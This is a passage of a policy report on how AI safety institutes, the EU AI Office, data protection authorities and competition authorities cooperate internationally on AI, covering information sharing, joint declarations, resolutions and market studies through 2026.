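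The AI Office handles both testing and enforcement. In July 2026 it had 145 staff in six teams, including 38 in AI safety and 34 in regulation and compliance (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Technopolis Group's *AI safety project work the European Commission's AI Office* describes an AI Office contract to develop risk models and evaluations that will support enforcement of the AI Act. AI Office staff also co-wrote a paper in the journal *Science* on how much testing regulators can reasonably expect of developers, summarised in the European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026). A company that shares a result with the Network therefore has little reason to assume that the AI Office's testers will withhold it from enforcement staff.

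### Why companies might share less

The difficulty arises in five steps:

1. A developer gives a safety institute an unreleased model to test. In Britain it does so voluntarily.
2. The institute finds a fault, for example that a certain kind of request gets past the model's safeguards.
3. The institute discusses the fault with other members of the Network, including the AI Office. Even a general remark could tell the AI Office which documents to demand.
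4. The AI Office demands the documents, finds a breach of the AI Act, and the Commission fines the developer.
5. Other developers see this and give institutes less, or insist that the institutes pass nothing on. The institutes then learn less about new models, and so does everyone who relies on them.

A developer that suspects its information could reach an enforcer has a reason to withhold it, even without an actual fine.

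*Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (Thurnherr, 2025) describes a similar problem. If an institute shares company information too widely, companies may withhold it in future, which is particularly damaging when the institute has no power to demand it or doesn't know what to ask for. Thurnherr is mainly concerned with trade secrets and leaks to competitors, but the AI Office's powers also expose companies to the risk of a fine.

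The extra risk may be small for released models. The largest developers must already give the AI Office information about their risk assessments, and the Office can now demand more. A tip from a safety institute would matter mostly if it concerned an unreleased model or a fault the AI Office would not have thought to look for.

### Who got access to models in 2026

Early in 2026, companies seemed to be giving models to institutes that cannot punish them and keeping them from the Commission, as they would if fear of fines drove their decisions. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reported that AISI had tested Mythos, while it was unclear whether the AI Office had access. Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials were due to meet Anthropic in San Francisco at the end of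 May to ask for the model.

Another explanation comes from Particle.news' *EU Escalates Push for Access to Anthropic's Cyber‑Capable Mythos*, which reports that Anthropic told EU officials it would have to consult the US administration before sharing the model with foreign governments. Particle.news is a news aggregator and so a weak source on its own, but later events also support this explanation.

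In June, Anthropic was preparing to give Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The same month, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to AISI, though comparable American organisations had received it, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Later in September, Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get OpenAI's or Anthropic's next models. At the time, the White House had asked developers to wait for US reviews.

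The British institute has no power to fine anyone, so fear of fines cannot explain why it lost access, and American policy is a better explanation. The ENISA case is harder to interpret, because ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and a company wary of regulators might well prefer ENISA to the AI Office. But IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI gave a new model to the Commission itself while the Commission was still trying to get Mythos. A company may therefore share with its regulator when it sees an advantage. These are only a few decisions by two companies, and OpenAI shared its model before the Commission could fine it under the AI Act, so companies may behave differently now.

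### Sorting what to share

AISI and the AI Office could decide in advance which work to do together. *Looking Ahead*, a policy brief by Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues from an Oxford research centre, proposes four levels of contact between the two bodies and suggests that other members of the Network could use the same scheme.

| Level | When it fits | Testing models | Reporting incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
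| Collaborate | Low sensitivity, and the task is urgent or too big for one body | Test released models together | Build a common register |
| Coordinate | Low sensitivity, and each body has different strengths | Agree who tests which systems | Agree what counts as an incident |
| Communicate | Both gain from shared knowledge, but neither needs to change its plans | Share testing tools | Pass on incidents reported at home |
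| Keep separate | Sensitive information, different priorities, or too little benefit for the effort | Run tests that need confidential information or special access | Monitor the most sensitive incidents, such as cyber attacks on AI companies |

The scheme sorts work mostly by sensitivity rather than by subject. AISI and the AI Office could test released models together but would test unreleased ones separately. This would interrupt the chain at the third step, where the institute discusses its findings, but the AI Office would also miss the early warnings that would help it most.

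However, Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues also suggest in the brief that AISI's tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers could help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. A developer could then benefit legally from a good result in a voluntary British test, but it would also have to consider how EU regulators might respond to a bad one.

Thurnherr's own paper applies a similar idea to what the British and American institutes should share with the whole Network. They should share evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of incidents by default. They should decide case by case whether to share detailed testing methods and, once a model is public, test results. They should normally withhold pre-release test results, access to unreleased models and companies' trade secrets, though they might share some of this with a trusted ally.

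The paper gives several reasons for sharing more. If institutes agree on methods, companies face fewer conflicting demands and have less to gain by moving to the country with the weakest standards. Smaller institutes can contribute sooner if they do not have to repeat others' work. The two institutes closest to the leading developers also earn trust by being open. But each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, and a detailed method for drawing out a model's dangerous abilities could help someone misuse the model. Too much sharing could also lead every institute to adopt the same methods and miss the same faults.

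The Canadian institute would share more than Thurnherr would in at least one area. It suggests in ISED's post that evaluators could securely send trusted bodies, such as members of the Network, results describing how to break a model's safeguards. The AI Office is a member, so the possible recipients include a regulator. The post has no separate rule for members that can fine the developer, although that case most needs one.

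### Should the Network serve regulators?

One argument for keeping the Network out of regulation is that involvement could threaten its survival. Its members' governments disagree about whether to regulate AI at all. If the Network began producing evidence for EU enforcement, the US, which favours voluntary standards, might leave. The Network would then lose the institute with the closest access to most of the leading developers. Companies would also have a new reason to keep information from the remaining members.

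Supporters of closer ties can reply that a regulator has belonged to the Network from the beginning without causing any member to leave. Staying technical did not protect AISI's access to new models either. *Safer together*, an essay published on the OECD's AI policy website before the San Francisco meeting, warned that institutes should not rely too heavily on one another because a political shift could end their cooperation. The reply is only partly convincing, because the AI Office spent most of its time in the Network without the power to fine developers. Those years therefore show little about how companies or the US will react now.

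The case for closer ties is that the Network cannot do much to enforce its findings without a regulator. An institute that finds a dangerous fault can only ask the developer to fix it, whereas the AI Office can require a fix. Closer ties could also spare developers from repeating the same test in each country, since *Safer together* proposes that members recognise one another's evaluations. Christoph also sees a benefit for regulators in other countries, who can build on the information about models that EU enforcement produces if it is reliable and in a form they can use.

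One practical objection is Christoph's warning that enforcement might produce paperwork that satisfies the law but reveals little about safety. Another is that the AI Office is small for its task, although the Commission has asked for 38 more posts. Closer ties would also serve the members unequally, since a test designed around the AI Act would be less useful to a country without a similar law.

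The case for sharing methods through the Network is stronger than the case for sharing findings about particular companies. The AI Office can use the Network's advice on record-keeping or automated marking without learning anything confidential, and most of what the Network has published so far is of this kind. It would also be difficult for the AI Office to give the Network information about companies, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission to keep what it obtains confidential. The article allows exchanges with "regulatory authorities" in non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality arrangements, but a safety institute such as AISI, which has no regulatory powers, may not qualify.

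## Joint statements by data protection authorities

The EU AI Office can work inside the Network because it is a member. Data protection authorities have mostly cooperated on AI elsewhere, usually by signing joint statements. A signature is good evidence that an authority accepted the wording at the time, but it does not prove that the authority changed how it investigates companies or what it asks of them. Evidence of such a change would have to come from something more practical, such as a shared guideline, a test that several authorities run in the same way, or a joint inquiry into a company.

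### The declaration of 11 February 2025

On the second day of the Paris summit, five data protection authorities signed a joint declaration at a side event organised by two of them, the French CNIL and the South Korean PIPC. The CNIL's *Data governance and AI* (2025) lists the other three as the UK's ICO, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) and the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner. A chair or commissioner signed for each authority, and no ministers did.

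The CNIL's *Joint statement on building trustworthy data governance frameworks* (2025) begins with why AI is difficult to supervise. Many businesses around the world handle the data, including those that assemble and label datasets, train and host models, and build products on them. They use huge amounts of data, and the technology changes quickly. The authorities also argue that inappropriate data processing is often the cause of discrimination, misinformation and hallucination (when a model makes things up). This is a broad claim, since a chatbot can produce a false statement even if its developer handled all the training data lawfully.

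The authorities then made five commitments:

1. They would develop a shared understanding of the lawful grounds for using personal data to train AI, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. The relevant factors include the purpose of the AI, the kind of data, what people could reasonably expect, and the steps a developer takes to reduce risks.
2. They would exchange information and agree on what safety measures are proportionate. These measures should rest on scientific evidence, suit different uses of AI and change as the technology does.
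3. They would monitor the technical and social effects of AI, drawing "when possible" on the expertise of academics, businesses, NGOs and other public bodies.
4. They would reduce legal uncertainty and leave room for innovation, for example through regulatory sandboxes and the sharing of best practices.
5. They would work more closely with other authorities, including those for competition, consumer protection and intellectual property, so that the different rules on AI fit together.

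The first commitment applies to lawful grounds "in our respective jurisdictions", which leaves each country's law unchanged. A developer that relies on a legitimate interest in France, for instance, could still need a different justification in Australia. The second commitment is also vague, because it refers to "safety measures" without giving an example. The CNIL's own summary calls these "security measures", which could mean little more than protecting data from theft.

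The declaration has no deadlines and no requirement to report on progress. Most of the commitments are to do more of what the authorities already did, so it would be difficult to show that an authority had broken one.

### Two declarations from one summit

The summit's declaration does not mention the regulators' declaration, and nothing in the regulators' text except its date connects it with the summit. The CNIL made the connection in its announcements, where it described the event as part of the summit in February 2025 and, more accurately, as a side event in September.

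The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) does not mention privacy, personal data or data protection authorities. The word "data" appears once, in a list of subjects for technical assistance. The governments called for AI based on human rights, which could include privacy. They also wanted to avoid market concentration and to protect consumers and intellectual property. These last three aims fall within the fields of the three kinds of authority with which the data protection regulators promised to work.

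The governments acknowledged the AI work of the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the G7 and others. They did not mention the Global Privacy Assembly, although it had been adopting texts on AI since 2018. The regulators signed their declaration on the summit's last day, probably too late to influence the governments' text.

The lists of signatories also differ. The summit's declaration lists 57 countries, counting Estonia once although it appears twice. They include France, South Korea, Ireland and Australia but not the UK, even though the British regulator, the ICO, signed a text on AI in Paris. This fits the ICO's legal independence from ministers, and it means that a regulator's signature does not reliably indicate its government's position.

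### From five signatories to twenty

The PIPC used the Global Privacy Assembly, which it hosted in Seoul from 15 to 19 September 2025, to add signatories to the declaration. A ceremony on 17 September brought the total to twenty, according to the CNIL's *Joint Statement on Trustworthy Data Governance for AI* (2025).

| Region | Signed in February 2025 | Joined by September 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
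| Europe | France, Ireland, UK | Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Finland, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 14 |
| Asia-Pacific | Australia, South Korea | Hong Kong, Macao, New Zealand | 5 |
| North America | None | Canada | 1 |
| Africa | None | None | 0 |
| Latin America | None | None | 0 |

Thirteen of the twenty signatories are from EU countries. They already apply the same law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and coordinate through the European Data Protection Board, so agreeing on general wording was probably easy for them. The seven signatures from outside the EU are more informative because those authorities work under separate laws. But even within the EU, authorities from 14 of the 27 member states did not sign.

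The Future of Privacy Forum, a data policy think tank, reports in *GPA 2025* (2025) that more than 140 authorities from over 90 countries belong to the Assembly. The twenty signatories equal about a seventh of that number. None comes from Africa or Latin America, although seven African and four Latin American countries are on the summit's list. None comes from the United States either, where most leading AI developers are based, or from Japan, although its government signed the summit's declaration.

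A missing signature does not prove that an authority objected to the text or had no interest in AI. Argentina's regulator did not sign, but it co-sponsored a resolution on AI at the same Assembly. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, reports in *International Data Protection Authorities Issue Joint Statement on Privacy Risks* (2026) that 61 authorities issued a joint statement in February 2026 on AI-generated images of real people. Authorities may find it easier to support a text about a specific harm than one about data governance in general.

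The signatories in Seoul said they hoped more "like-minded" authorities would join. Twenty had signed as of that ceremony, and more may have signed since.

### The G7 roundtable of June 2026

Japanese and American regulators do meet several of the signatories in the roundtable of G7 data protection and privacy authorities. The CNIL chaired the roundtable's 2026 meeting in Paris on 25 and 26 June. In their communiqué, the G7 Data Protection and Privacy Authorities (2026) identified four challenges with AI agents: the agents act with considerable autonomy, they make automated decisions, people intervene less, and many companies can be involved in supplying a single agent. The authorities agreed to keep sharing information "to improve our collective knowledge of these systems".

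The communiqué announced no joint guidance or tests on AI agents, a modest outcome compared with the authorities' work on other subjects. They issued a separate statement on checking children's ages online. The ICO led a paper on connected home devices, such as toys and speakers, and the CNIL compiled the authorities' approaches to smart glasses. The authorities may have needed to understand agents better first, since the technology was newer.

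On enforcement, the authorities welcomed the sharing of information "where possible" and a Japanese project to collect their public enforcement cases in one place. This could help an authority see how others had handled a similar complaint. It would be less useful for a joint inquiry, because authorities need to exchange evidence before a case becomes public.

The roundtable also had guests, several of whom represented wider networks.

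| Guest | Represented by |
|---|---|
| Executive committee of the Global Privacy Assembly | Its chair, the Privacy Commissioner of Canada |
| Global Privacy Enforcement Network | US Federal Trade Commission |
| Asia Pacific Privacy Authorities Forum | Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission |
| Association of French-speaking data protection authorities | Data Protection Commissioner of Mauritius |
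| Committee of Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty | Argentina's data protection authority |
| South Korea's PIPC | Itself |
| OECD | Its own representatives |

The only African and Latin American authorities at the G7 meeting were guests from Mauritius and Argentina, and neither represented its region. Mauritius represented French-speaking authorities, and Argentina represented the committee of a European treaty that countries outside Europe can join. The communiqué was the G7 members' own text, so attending as a guest did not amount to signing it.

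The roundtable was more closely connected to governments than the Paris declaration was. The regulators quoted the G7's digital ministers on age checks and cross-border data flows and described how they would take up both subjects, but did not quote them on AI agents. The United States will chair the next roundtable in 2027, which will give an American authority more say over the agenda.

### The Global Privacy Assembly's resolutions on AI

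Data protection authorities agreed on texts about AI well before governments held a summit on it. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Adopted Resolutions* include a 2018 declaration on ethics and data protection in AI and a 2020 resolution on accountability in the development and use of AI. Resolutions on generative AI and on AI in employment followed in 2023. According to the European Data Protection Supervisor's *International conferences*, the Assembly met in Bermuda from 15 to 20 October that year, which was less than two weeks before the Bletchley summit.

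At the Seoul Assembly in 2025, members adopted two more resolutions on AI. One concerns the collection, use and disclosure of personal data to train models. Bermuda's privacy commissioner, PrivCom, which co-sponsored the resolution, says Australia's authority submitted it and describes it as a call for developers to handle such data lawfully, fairly and transparently. Digital Policy Alert's *Global Privacy Assembly adopted Resolution on collection, use and disclosure* dates its adoption to 19 September, two days after the signing ceremony.

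The other is the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on meaningful human oversight of decisions involving AI systems* (2025). Canada's privacy commissioner submitted it for the Assembly's working group on AI. The co-sponsors included the authorities of Argentina, Belgium, Bulgaria, France and the Canadian province of British Columbia. Co-sponsorship indicates that an authority was prepared to promote the text, which a vote in favour would not, but it does not indicate whether the authority applies it.

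The next Assembly met in Brussels from 16 to 19 November 2026. It adopted a resolution on agentic AI, five months after the G7 authorities had promised only to share information on the subject. Other resolutions covered AI in education and privacy-enhancing technologies, which are methods for using data while revealing less about individuals. The CNIL's *AI and Education* sets out the education resolution's eleven principles for schools, public authorities and technology companies. For example, the child's best interests come first, data collection needs a legal basis and a strictly limited purpose, and organisations should assess privacy risks.

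In the education resolution, the authorities also committed to raising awareness of the risks, encouraging members to develop further guidelines based on the resolution, promoting it to policymakers, working with children's organisations, stressing the need for legislation, and sharing resources with one another. A member could do most of this without changing how it supervises schools or companies. Further guidelines would be the easiest result to check, because each authority would have to publish its own.

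On the opening day of the Brussels meeting, 방 (2026) reported in ZDNet Korea, in *개보위, 글로벌 프라이버시 리더십 발휘*, that the PIPC's chair, Song Kyung-hee, was due to lead a workshop on the Assembly's strategy for 2027–2030 and hold separate talks with the authorities of Japan, Ireland, the Netherlands and Brazil. The Korean delegation also planned to meet privacy staff from Google and Meta. Ireland and the Netherlands had signed the joint declaration by then, but Japan and Brazil were not among the twenty signatories.

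Smaller authorities can gain from such meetings even if the resolutions have little effect. Brent Homan, Guernsey's data protection commissioner, said that international work gave his office "early insight into emerging risks" and access to expertise, according to the Guernsey Press' *ODPA at Global Privacy Assembly* (2026). His office led a discussion with regulators from Brazil, East Africa and South Korea on how authorities can be effective in the age of AI. Regions missing from the joint declaration therefore took part in the Assembly's work on AI.

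### What can be traced to the five commitments

Several later projects cover the same subjects as the declaration, but it is harder to show that the declaration led to them, because national law already required the authorities to do much of this work.

#### Lawful grounds for training data

The Assembly's resolution on training data is a shared text on the subject of the Paris declaration's first commitment. Australia's authority, one of the declaration's five original signatories, submitted it. The resolution may follow directly from the declaration, but Australia's authority might have proposed it anyway, since many Assembly members faced the same legal question about AI training.

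Ireland offers better evidence of changed practice. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) is the lead EU regulator for a number of global technology companies. Several of them had planned to train AI models on private messages obtained through AI agents. An agent connected to a person's email, for example, can also read messages from friends and colleagues who may not know that the agent exists. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (4 December 2026), the DPC announced that the companies had agreed not to train on private communications. It considers such training a breach of the GDPR.

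The DPC said it would continue this work with authorities in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. It did not mention the Paris declaration, and three of the declaration's five original signatories (the UK, South Korea and Australia) are outside that area. Two months earlier, the ICO had obtained promises from ten developers through a British inquiry. The two regulators pursued similar aims, but these announcements do not show that they held a joint inquiry.

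The signatories also do not apply identical requirements. The French and Irish authorities belong to the European Data Protection Board, and Jameson found that the Board's expectations on AI training broadly match the ICO's but differ in some details. Twenty months after the declaration, the regulators therefore had a shared understanding on the main points, but a developer still had to check the British and EU rules separately.

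#### Safety measures

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, has drafted guidelines that could provide a common standard for some safeguards, although they come from a treaty body and not from the group that signed in Paris. *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they cover the information chatbots store about their users, the use of AI agents and leaks of training data. The Council planned to adopt them in November 2026. The PIPC, a signatory from outside Europe, was due to attend that month's meeting of the Convention 108 committee as an observer, which gave it a chance to follow the work.

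Data protection authorities can also run common tests. In the Global Privacy Enforcement Network's "sweeps", authorities check many websites or apps for the same problems. The latest sweep, whose results Guernsey's office presented in Brussels, covered children's privacy and measured progress since a similar exercise about ten years earlier. Authorities could test AI agents in the same way, each giving an agent the same tasks and checking whether it revealed personal data. The safety institutes did something similar in their third joint test.

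#### Monitoring

In autumn 2026, at least three of the original signatories were studying AI agents. Kim Byung-pil, a professor at KAIST, surveyed 15 organisations that develop or use AI and presented his findings to a policy council of South Korea's PIPC on 23 September. The ICO called for evidence in October, and the DPC questioned companies in the weeks before its December statement.

In *AI가 '알아서' 일하는 에이전틱 AI 시대⋯"정보 승인·책임 기준 세워야*, a report for the news site iNews24, 최 (2026) reported that organisations generally required a person to approve an agent's riskier actions, such as making payments, changing personal data or sending it outside the organisation. Eight of the 15 organisations were unsure how the law divides responsibility among the companies involved. 최 also reported that the PIPC planned to use the results in guidance by the end of the year.

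In Paris, the authorities promised this kind of monitoring, with help from academics and businesses. However, each authority began a separate study under its national powers. A common questionnaire would have let them compare answers across countries, often from the same developers.

#### Legal certainty

National guidance can reduce uncertainty for companies. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) includes chapters on the legal basis for processing data, people's right to object and common mistakes in documentation. It draws on the commission's supervision of AI from 2021 to 2025, much of which predates the declaration, so it is weak evidence that the declaration had an effect. Regulatory sandboxes, which the declaration gives as an example of support for innovation, are also weak evidence in the UK and France, because the ICO and the CNIL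 had both run them for several years by 2025.

The signatories committed to sharing best practices, which would let a regulator learn from a foreign sandbox trial, but they did not promise to accept each other's results. A company that operates in several countries would benefit more from a sandbox whose results other authorities accepted.

#### Work with other authorities

The fifth commitment has the longest history. Data protection authorities adopted resolutions on working with consumer authorities in 2017 and 2018, and added competition authorities in a third resolution in 2019. In Britain, the ICO already belonged to the DRCF. Continued cooperation of this kind would therefore not show that the declaration had changed anything. A joint guideline with an intellectual property office on data copied from the web, which can contain both personal details and copyrighted work, would be one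 example of new evidence. All twenty signatories are data protection authorities, so the declaration records their wish to cooperate but not the agreement of the other authorities.

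## Communiqués and market studies by competition authorities

Competition authorities, like data protection authorities, have done most of their international work on AI in their own forums, meeting mostly through the OECD, the G7 and the International Competition Network. The chair of India's CCI spoke at the New Delhi summit, but the summit attendance records list few such appearances.

| Date | Meeting or text | Who took part | Subject |
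|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | First technology forum of the International Competition Network | More than 20 authorities | Technical skills for investigations |
| June 2024 | OECD hearing | Competition authorities, two academics and a business group | AI, data and competition |
| July 2024 | Joint statement | European Commission, CMA, US Justice Department and FTC | Generative AI |
| October 2024 | G7 summit in Rome | G7 authorities and policymakers, European Commission and OECD | Generative AI |
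| October 2025 | G7 summit in Ottawa | G7 authorities and policymakers | Prices set by algorithms |
| December 2026 | G7 summit in Paris | G7 authorities and government representatives | Key inputs into AI |

Like the data protection authorities' statements, these communiqués show what the authorities agreed on better than they show what the authorities did next. Market studies reveal more of an authority's reasoning and sometimes contain new evidence.

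### The joint statement of July 2024

On 23 July 2024 the heads of four competition authorities published a common position on generative AI, *Joint statement on competition in generative AI foundation models and AI products* (Vestager, Cardell and colleagues, 2024). They were Margrethe Vestager of the European Commission, Sarah Cardell of the CMA, Jonathan Kanter of the US Justice Department's antitrust division and Lina Khan of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Justice Department and the FTC share the enforcement of US competition law.

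Digital Policy Alert lists three main risks in the statement:

- **Control of key inputs.** A few companies could control what everyone needs to build AI, and so decide who can compete.
- **Market power that lasts or spreads.** A company that is already dominant elsewhere could use that position in AI, for instance by making its own assistant the default on phones that run its software.
- **Arrangements between important companies.** A large company could use investments or partnerships to neutralise a potential rival without buying it.

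The statement also covers the risk that algorithms help competitors to share sensitive information or fix prices.

The authorities set three principles to address these risks, which the law firm Akin Gump's *US, EU and UK Competition Authorities Publish Joint Statement on AI Competition* (2024) names as fair dealing, interoperability and choice. Fair dealing means a powerful company should not use its position to exclude others. Interoperability means products from different companies can work together, so a business can combine one company's model with another's cloud service. Choice means customers have real alternatives and can switch between them. The authorities wanted to act early because AI was developing quickly.

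The joint statement's three risks almost exactly match three concerns from a report the CMA published in April 2024: control of critical inputs, the use of strong positions in digital markets to dominate AI, and partnerships that harm competition. A CMA official had described these concerns to the OECD about six weeks before the joint statement. At the same meeting, the EU's representative also raised bottlenecks in inputs and the relationships between large companies, so the four authorities were probably already close to agreement.

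### What the authorities mean by key inputs

The OECD's Competition Committee, where competition officials from many countries meet, held a hearing on AI on 13 June 2024. The OECD's *Summary of the Hearing on Artificial intelligence, data and competition* (2025) gives the fullest public account of how the authorities think about the inputs to AI. Most of them named computing power, data and technical expertise, and the French delegation added energy.

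| Input | Why a developer needs it | How control of it can shut out a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Large models need huge numbers of specialised processors | A supplier can serve favoured customers first |
| Cloud computing | Many developers rent their computing capacity | A provider can lock in start-ups with free credits, or charge rivals of its own AI products more |
| Data | Models learn from it, and specialised models need data that is not on the open web | An owner can sell it exclusively to one developer or keep it for itself |
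| Skilled staff | Few people have experience of building the most advanced models | A richer company can hire away a rival's team |
| Energy | Data centres use large amounts of electricity | A company that also controls power generation can supply itself first |

At the hearing, the French delegation raised the concern that cloud credits, which help start-ups at first, can later lock them in to one provider. The provider gives a start-up free computing time, and the start-up builds its systems around that provider's tools. When the credits run out, moving elsewhere means rebuilding those systems. The provider can then raise its prices or ask for favourable terms, and a competing provider has little chance of winning the customer.

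Data can have the same effect in a narrower field. The American delegation gave the example of healthcare, where a company with exclusive data could build specialised models, such as ones for genetics, and dominate that market even if general-purpose models remained competitive. Turkey's delegation was less worried about data for now, because most popular models were known to use only publicly available data, though it expected this source to run out. Developers could then use synthetic (computer-generated) data, but models trained on too much of it can get worse over time.

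#### Disagreements at the hearing

Thibault Schrepel, a law professor in Amsterdam, doubted that inputs were such a high barrier. He pointed to models that did well with smaller datasets and to developers such as Mistral and xAI, which he said had fewer than 50 employees. He also argued that open models give other companies lasting access to the technology. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, thought it too early to conclude that existing competition law was inadequate.

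The American and British delegations favoured earlier action. The Americans argued that a modest intervention at the right time can make a much larger one unnecessary later, since repairing a market afterwards is slow, costly and imperfect. Yong Lim, a law professor in Seoul, took a middle position. He warned that predictions about AI markets often fail and that AI agents, then just emerging, could disrupt the existing order. But he did not want authorities to be passive, and suggested that they ask companies for evidence of the benefits of their conduct.

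Later figures partly support both sides. By May 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the global market for AI agents, according to the French authority. OpenAI and Anthropic both began as small companies, as Schrepel's argument would predict. But both also took large investments from cloud computing providers, the kind of partnership that worried the authorities.

### The G7 competition summits

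The G7's competition authorities have met to discuss digital markets since 2019, following a French initiative. They held their 2023 summit in Tokyo in November, the week after the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. According to the French Autorité de la concurrence, the communiqué mentioned generative AI and was the first in which the G7 authorities took a common position on risks to competition. The UK's CMA had been absent from the safety summit but had another international forum for AI within days.

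These summits are less independent of governments than the Global Privacy Assembly. The 2024 summit in Rome took place because G7 industry and digital ministers had called for it, and policymakers attended alongside the authorities. According to the Autorité de la concurrence, all G7 countries, the European Commission and the OECD took part.

The Rome communiqué set out competition concerns and guiding principles for AI markets. In its summary, the FTC lists two main dangers, concentrated market power and the use of AI for collusion or improper information sharing, and says both call for vigilance and timely enforcement. The communiqué covers much the same issues as the July statement, but Germany, France, Italy, Japan and Canada also agreed to it. Japan and Canada were the more significant additions, because the Commission had already signed in July on behalf of EU competition enforcement,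 which includes France, Germany and Italy.

The Ottawa summit a year later had a narrower subject. Autorité de la concurrence's *Le Canada tient un Sommet du G7* (2025) reports that it dealt with algorithmic pricing and ended on 2 October. Companies increasingly let software set their prices. If several competitors use the same software, or programs that react to one another, their prices may rise together without any agreement to raise them. This is a familiar competition problem in a new form, and it has little to do with the most advanced models that safety institutes test.

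#### Paris, December 2026

On 4 December 2026, the authorities returned to the subject of companies that build AI. Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026) names the Autorité and the DGCCRF, part of the economy ministry, as hosts. The French version, *La France accueille le Sommet des autorités de concurrence du G7* (2026), describes the participants as competition authorities and government representatives.

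G7 digital ministers had welcomed the plan in May and said the summit would examine inputs such as computing power, data, energy and talent. Energy was a recent addition to the list. Two years earlier, in 2024, France had raised it as a possible future problem, citing a deal between Microsoft and a nuclear fusion company.

The French notices do not list the authorities that attended or the signatories of any communiqué. All the G7 members took part in Rome, so they may well have done so in Paris, but attendance would not prove that an authority agreed to a text. The American position matters most here, because the officials who signed for the United States in 2024 have since left office.

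### Two market studies

The French study is an opinion, a form of published advice that finds no company guilty of anything. Autorité de la concurrence's *Opinion 26-A-05 of July 17, 2026* (2026) deals with AI agents and follows an opinion from 2024 on the resources needed to build generative AI. To offer an agent, a company needs three things:

- access to a generative model, on which the agent runs
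- good data to improve its performance
- enough computing capacity to run it for its users, known as inference capacity.

The Autorité also tested how two agents help people find things to buy, and in particular how they refer to their sources. This matters because a shopper may consult only the agent. A shop ranked low in ordinary search results can still attract customers, but shoppers may never see a shop that the agent leaves out. The test covered only recommendations because agents that complete purchases on their own were not yet available in France.

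The opinion describes agents as entry points to the internet that are turning into platforms, where people can use other companies' services without leaving the agent. Clubic's *L'Autorité de la concurrence pointe la mainmise d'OpenAI, Anthropic et Google* (2026) presented the market leaders' hold on agents and the risks of automated shopping as the opinion's main warnings. The EU delegation had already told the OECD hearing that the bottlenecks in inputs were fairly well understood, and that authorities also had to consider who controls access to consumers.

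The 84% figure is a share of the world market in only one month, and the leaders' positions could change quickly when a competitor releases a better model. A large share is also not illegal by itself. An authority would still have to show that a dominant company had abused its position.

India's CCI raised similar concerns in its 2025 market study, which its chair summarised in New Delhi. The CCI's warning about charging people different prices for the same product applies to any company that uses AI, such as a shop or an airline, and a regulator could not address it by widening access to chips or data.

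### How much do the texts say about safety?

Safety is a minor topic in the authorities' work. The FTC's summary of the Rome communiqué covers market power, collusion and wide access to the benefits of AI, but not dangerous models. At the OECD hearing, the CMA used the language closest to that of a safety institute. Its six principles for foundation models included transparency, which covers accurate information about a model's risks and limitations, and accountability for those who develop and deploy models.

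Two smaller delegations went further. Austria's delegation wanted AI systems that make decisions to be explainable to competition authorities. It also called for common international standards and suggested the OECD as a suitable place to write them. Singapore's competition authority was helping to extend a software toolkit that companies use to test their AI systems against good practice, and wanted it to detect algorithmic collusion and self-preferencing too. Singapore also belongs to the Network, so safety tests and competition tests could realistically share tools there.

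The July 2024 statement touches on safety in its principle of interoperability. The authorities said they would look closely at any claim that interoperability requires sacrifices of privacy or security. They evidently suspected that a dominant company might use security as an excuse to keep rivals out. Sometimes, however, the security concern would be valid. In the Network's third joint test, AI agents often mishandled tasks on data leaks and fraud, so a company required to open its email service to a competitor's agent could have good reason to hesitate. A competition authority would need technical help to tell whether it did.

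Competition is an equally minor topic in the summit declarations. The Bletchley Declaration of 2023 lists concerns including fairness, accountability and privacy, but does not mention market power. The Paris declaration of 2025 calls for avoiding market concentration but does not explain how. Competition and AI governance are linked more often outside the summits. Lim told the OECD hearing that current work on AI governance frequently identifies market concentration and monopoly power as significant risks.

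The OECD is one of the few places where AI regulators and competition authorities meet. Juraj Čorba, who chaired its working party on AI governance, opened the hearing and offered the working party's support to the competition authorities. He pointed out that the OECD's AI Principles advise governments to review their rules to encourage innovation and competition for trustworthy AI.

### Is concentration a danger or a brake?

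In September 2026 the EU's top competition enforcer argued that competition reduces the risks of AI, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*. This could be true for several reasons. If thousands of products depend on one model, a single fault affects them all at once. If customers have no alternative, they cannot punish a developer for carelessness, and a government will hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals and banks rely on. A very large company can also influence the rules it must follow. Schrepel told the OECD that big companies often advocate regulation that they can afford and smaller ones cannot.

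Gail Slater, then head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, made a related argument about control over ideas in September 2025. She said the way developers build foundation models can impose implicit preferences on a wide range of products, and she thought competition was the best way to counter this.

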